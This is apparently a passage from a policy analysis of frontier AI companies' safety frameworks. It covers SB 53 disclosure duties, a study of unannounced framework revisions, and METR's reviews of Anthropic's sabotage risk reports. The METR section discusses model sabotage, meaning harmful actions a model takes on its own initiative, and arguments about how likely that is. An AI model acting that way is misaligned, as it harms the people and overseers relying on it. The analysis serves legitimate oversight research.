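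These scores measure whether a company has made a promise, and are a weak guide to whether the promise is any good. The biology company could earn a high mark for its 70% tier even if its models became dangerous at 50%. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%, and the researchers disclose this. Small differences in rank mean little. Meta finished a point ahead of Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch, a rating project that looked at more than frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

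The Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, qualitatively compared eight companies' governance with the Code's measures. It found that OpenAI had promised to publish summaries of the reasoning behind its deployment decisions for its more dangerous models. The promise was in the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, so at least one company had volunteered for a kind of duty to give reasons before SB 53 existed. The institute found no explanation of how xAI decides to deploy a model, and it could not tell which "leadership team" would decide at Meta.

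Its entry for Google DeepMind mixes two versions of the company's framework. The institute lists version 3.0 but takes the names of the councils that review safety plans from version 2.0. A later study of revisions describes a case where an "appropriate governance function" replaced three named councils, which is probably the same change. A reader of the indicator could easily think that Google DeepMind was still promising reviews by particular bodies.

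### Before and after January 2026

That later study, *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), is the closest thing so far to a before-and-after test. Zhu collected the public versions of the twelve companies' frameworks, matched each commitment with its counterpart in the next version, and checked whether the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post, disclosed the change. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered what the commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how binding it was, what the company would disclose, or what would follow from a test result.

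Suppose the biology company cuts outside testing from 100 hours to 50. If its changelog said "We reduced outside testing", Zhu would count the change as announced. "We revised our outside testing requirements" would count as a partial announcement, because readers would know where to look but not which way the rule had moved. If the changelog did not mention testing at all, the change would be silent. Zhu calculates two rates:

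strict rate = (silent changes + partly announced changes) ÷ all material changes

lenient rate = silent changes ÷ all material changes

Across eight revisions that came with some account of the changes, Zhu found 392 material changes, of which 118 were silent and 134 were only partly announced. The strict rate, which counts both groups, was 64%, and the lenient rate, which counts only silent changes, was 30%. The strict rate was 60% in the three revisions completed before SB 53 took effect and 67% in the five that followed.

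That rise does not mean that companies became less open, because the later group includes three companies that the earlier one does not. Zhu's figures allow a comparison by company:

| Company | Strict rate before 2026 | Strict rate in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 56% of 79 changes | 67% of 86 changes |
| Google DeepMind | 75% of 32 changes | 48% of 27 changes |
| OpenAI | 57% of 42 changes | No revision in the study |
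| Meta | No revision in the study | 67% of 81 changes |
| Microsoft | No revision in the study | 86% of 21 changes |
| Naver | No revision in the study | 71% of 24 changes |
| xAI | No account of 44 changes | No account of 44 changes |

Only Anthropic and Google DeepMind have rates from both before and after the date, and their rates moved in opposite directions. Their combined rate barely changed, going from 61% to 63%.

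Even this is a poor test of SB 53, because Anthropic's figures come from its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, not from the Frontier Compliance Framework it wrote for the act. Zhu found that the compliance framework has an itemised changelog for four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, and commits Anthropic to providing justifications within 30 days, in nearly the words of the statute. This is probably the clearest effect SB 53 has had on a company's documents. But Anthropic has withdrawn the three earlier versions from its website, so outsiders can't check the changelog against them.

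xAI's record is worse. Between December 2025 and June 2026 it weakened, removed or relocated 24 commitments, strengthened 10 and added 10, and Zhu found no account of any of this. If the document is xAI's framework under SB 53, the act required the company to publish a justification for any material modification.

Meta's 2026 revision contains 57 new commitments, more than any other revision in the study. This is some evidence that companies are promising more in public. The timing fits SB 53, which applies to Meta if it meets the act's thresholds, although Meta declined to sign the Code. But frameworks also grow because models gain new abilities and competitors set examples, and it is not possible to tell from a count of commitments which of these causes mattered.

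Zhu also reports that 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. That share falls to about 48% if commitments that companies added are counted too, so it is not clear that the frameworks became weaker overall. More troubling, companies failed to clearly announce 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient rate, the figures are nearly equal, at 33% and 30%, so companies usually gave some hint of a weakening but often did not say that the rule had become weaker.

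OpenAI's 2025 revision dropped a commitment to "continue to enable external research and government access" to its models. It left only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation, and none of the twelve items in the changelog mentioned the change. Google DeepMind once defined a research threshold partly as doubling the 2020–2024 pace of progress. It replaced this with "substantially accelerating from historical rates", while its announcement said that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

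Publication still makes the reasoning easier to check, because anyone who has both versions can find a silent change by comparing them, as Zhu did. Comparing versions works less well when a company replaces a file without changing its version number. Zhu found nine such replacements, two of which made material changes. A marked-up copy would solve most of this problem. When Anthropic moved from version 3.0 to 3.1 of its policy, the marked-up text showed all five material changes, but the company's written summaries omitted two.

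The exact percentages deserve some caution. Zhu worked alone and used Claude models for the first coding and the reliability checks, so Anthropic's models helped judge Anthropic's documents as well as other companies'. The models largely agreed about which changes were material, but much less about whether a company had announced a change fully or partly. On a sample of 50 commitments, agreement between Zhu's codes and those of two other Claude models fell below the usual threshold for even tentative conclusions. Grouping changes by section also lowers the strict rate from 64% to 49%.

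Better coding would not solve the problem of finding a comparison group. Comparing American states is a poor way to measure the effects of these laws, although *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the states as laboratories that are trying different approaches to AI. Bennear could compare chemical plants in states that required planning with plants in states that did not, but a frontier developer usually publishes one framework for the whole world. A company in Texas that sells its model in California cannot serve as an untreated case.

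Both large studies also leave out system cards, because a card describes one model at one time. They therefore measure how companies describe their rules, but provide little evidence about whether SB 53 has made the reasoning behind particular releases easier to check. A researcher could test this by comparing each company's last few system cards from 2025 with its first few from 2026, checking, for instance, whether each card includes a margin for error, the evidence that would change the company's conclusion, and how much access outside testers had.

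### METR's reviews of Anthropic's arguments

The best public evidence that outsiders can test a company's reasoning comes from a series of reviews by METR. In a 2025 pilot report on sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative, Anthropic argued that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. According to *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, the company wrote the report as practice for possible future obligations under its voluntary policy, and released it with an internal review and one by METR.

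METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains that Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts and other materials. METR could therefore judge whether the redacted passages mattered, which someone who reads only the redacted report cannot do. METR agreed with Anthropic's assessment of the risk, but it examined the company's argument and did not develop a separate one about how dangerous the models were.

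The process became more revealing when METR (2026) reviewed two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, dated February 11 and March 3, and published both reviews with an appendix on how they differed. METR expected Anthropic to update the public report along the lines of the March version, and promised another review if the published text differed in a way that affected its opinion. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the February version, found the evidence generally clear, with some places where more analysis would help. METR repeated that judgment in its review of the March version, so the revision had not removed the need for more analysis.

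In May METR did the same for another part of Anthropic's reasoning. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models posed very little catastrophic risk through automating research and development. METR (2026) published a review of the text it first received and an updated review that accounted for the changes it expected Anthropic to make. METR advised readers to use the original review. This seems right, because that review shows how strong the argument was before Anthropic had a reviewer's comments.

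METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) still includes two of METR's criticisms, so the expected changes had not fully answered them. The review questions the use of survey evidence, because METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to similar surveys. It also criticizes Anthropic's argument for overlooking the chance that models could greatly speed up AI research before they fully automate it. If a model did half the work of a research team, a report that covered only whether the model could replace the team might find little risk, although the team might already be moving much faster than anyone's safeguards.

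These reviews are good evidence that outsiders can check a written argument and that a company will revise it, but they are weaker evidence for a legal duty. Anthropic took part voluntarily. It began the practice before SB 53 took effect, and neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires a company to let an outsider examine its reasoning. A company that expected an unfavourable review might not ask for one, so the public record probably contains the arguments that companies were most willing to have tested.

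The reviews also came late. The pilot report covered models that Anthropic had already deployed, and METR published its reviews of the Opus 4.6 reports after that model's release. By the time of the May review, Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview, to which the argument about Opus 4.6 did not apply. A review published after a model's release can still improve the next report or lead the company to restrict the model, but it cannot influence the decision to release it.

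### Missing and thin documents

Other companies have sometimes published too little for a reviewer to test. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, although its draft framework had committed it to sharing evaluation results. That draft also contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4 exceeded them on cyber tests, and xAI's final framework, issued in August, no longer included them. This does not prove that xAI removed the thresholds because of Grok 4, but outsiders cannot rule it out without an explanation of the change.

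Six companies that made the promise in Seoul had not published a framework by the time Stelling and colleagues finished their assessment. They included Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, the Chinese developer also known as Z.ai. The Future of Life Institute also found no public framework for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. An average score for published frameworks therefore makes the industry look better than it is, because it leaves out companies that have published nothing.

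Such failures are also easy to exaggerate. *OmniCompliance-100K* reports that Mistral's model cards for its Mixtral models give benchmark scores but little detail about safety tests, and labels this a violation of SB 53's finding on transparency. But a legislative finding imposes no duties, and Mistral released the first Mixtral model about two years before the act took effect. Although the cards were thin, they did not violate SB 53, and a study that counted them as breaches would greatly overstate the number of offenders.

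### Whether any decision changed

A duty to give reasons changes a decision if a company would have released a model, but writing or defending its reasons led it to wait, add safeguards or limit access. To show this, a researcher would need to know what the company planned before it wrote its reasons, and companies rarely publish those plans.

The public cases do not meet this test. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests, and there is no public sign that a documentation duty played a part. Google said it had run more safety evaluations on its "Deep Think" mode after the Midas Project asked about them, so outside questions may have changed what the company did. But the mode was already available, and Google may have planned the evaluations anyway. METR's reviews concern changes to Anthropic's written arguments, which can improve without changing the release decision.

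Published frameworks at least identify who could change a decision. The Future of Life Institute notes that OpenAI's board committee "may reverse a decision or mandate a revised course of action". Under the Anthropic policy in force in 2025, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision, which then went to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. It would be more useful if companies also reported how often these bodies had sent a release back. Employees would have good reason to bring objections to OpenAI's committee if it had reversed one decision in ten, but might reasonably doubt that doing so was worthwhile if it had never reversed any.

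Some supporters of these laws think they can succeed even without changing a company's decision. According to Singer and colleagues, governments that regulate too early may entrench bad rules, while those that wait leave the public exposed. SB 53 is supposed to ease this dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. A report that fails to stop one release could still help a legislature write a sensible limit for the next. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's American Enterprise Institute report on the laws in California, New York and Illinois, similarly calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow.

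This is a reasonable argument for disclosure, but it depends on what companies disclose. A legislator could learn something from a record of how much each model improved after its release, but almost nothing from a company's statement that it had found the risks acceptable. The argument also works only if she can follow a company's commitments from one version to the next, which Zhu's results suggest is harder than it should be.

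### What the confidential reports may contain

Much less evidence is available on the Code, because companies send full Model Reports only to the AI Office. Outsiders cannot compare the public and private versions, tell whether the AI Office found a weak argument, or learn whether a company rewrote its reasons or postponed a release in response.

Companies may give the AI Office the safety margins and failure conditions that their system cards lack, or they may send longer versions of the same vague statements. A company with no public framework may still have given one to the AI Office. Mistral, for example, signed the Code, so if any of its models is subject to the Code's duties, the AI Office should have a framework that SaferAI could not score.

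Incident reports have the same problem. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* discusses a breach of an Australian government health portal in June 2026. OpenAI has not said whether it reported the breach to the AI Office, so outsiders can't know whether the reporting duty worked until OpenAI or the AI Office tells them.

The AI Office could answer some of these questions without publishing any company's secrets. As Zhu points out, it already receives every framework update from signatories, so it could calculate how often their changelogs leave out material changes. It could also publish how many Model Reports it questioned, how many companies then changed their reasoning, and how many changed a release. With so few signatories, it might have to combine several years' figures to avoid identifying a company.
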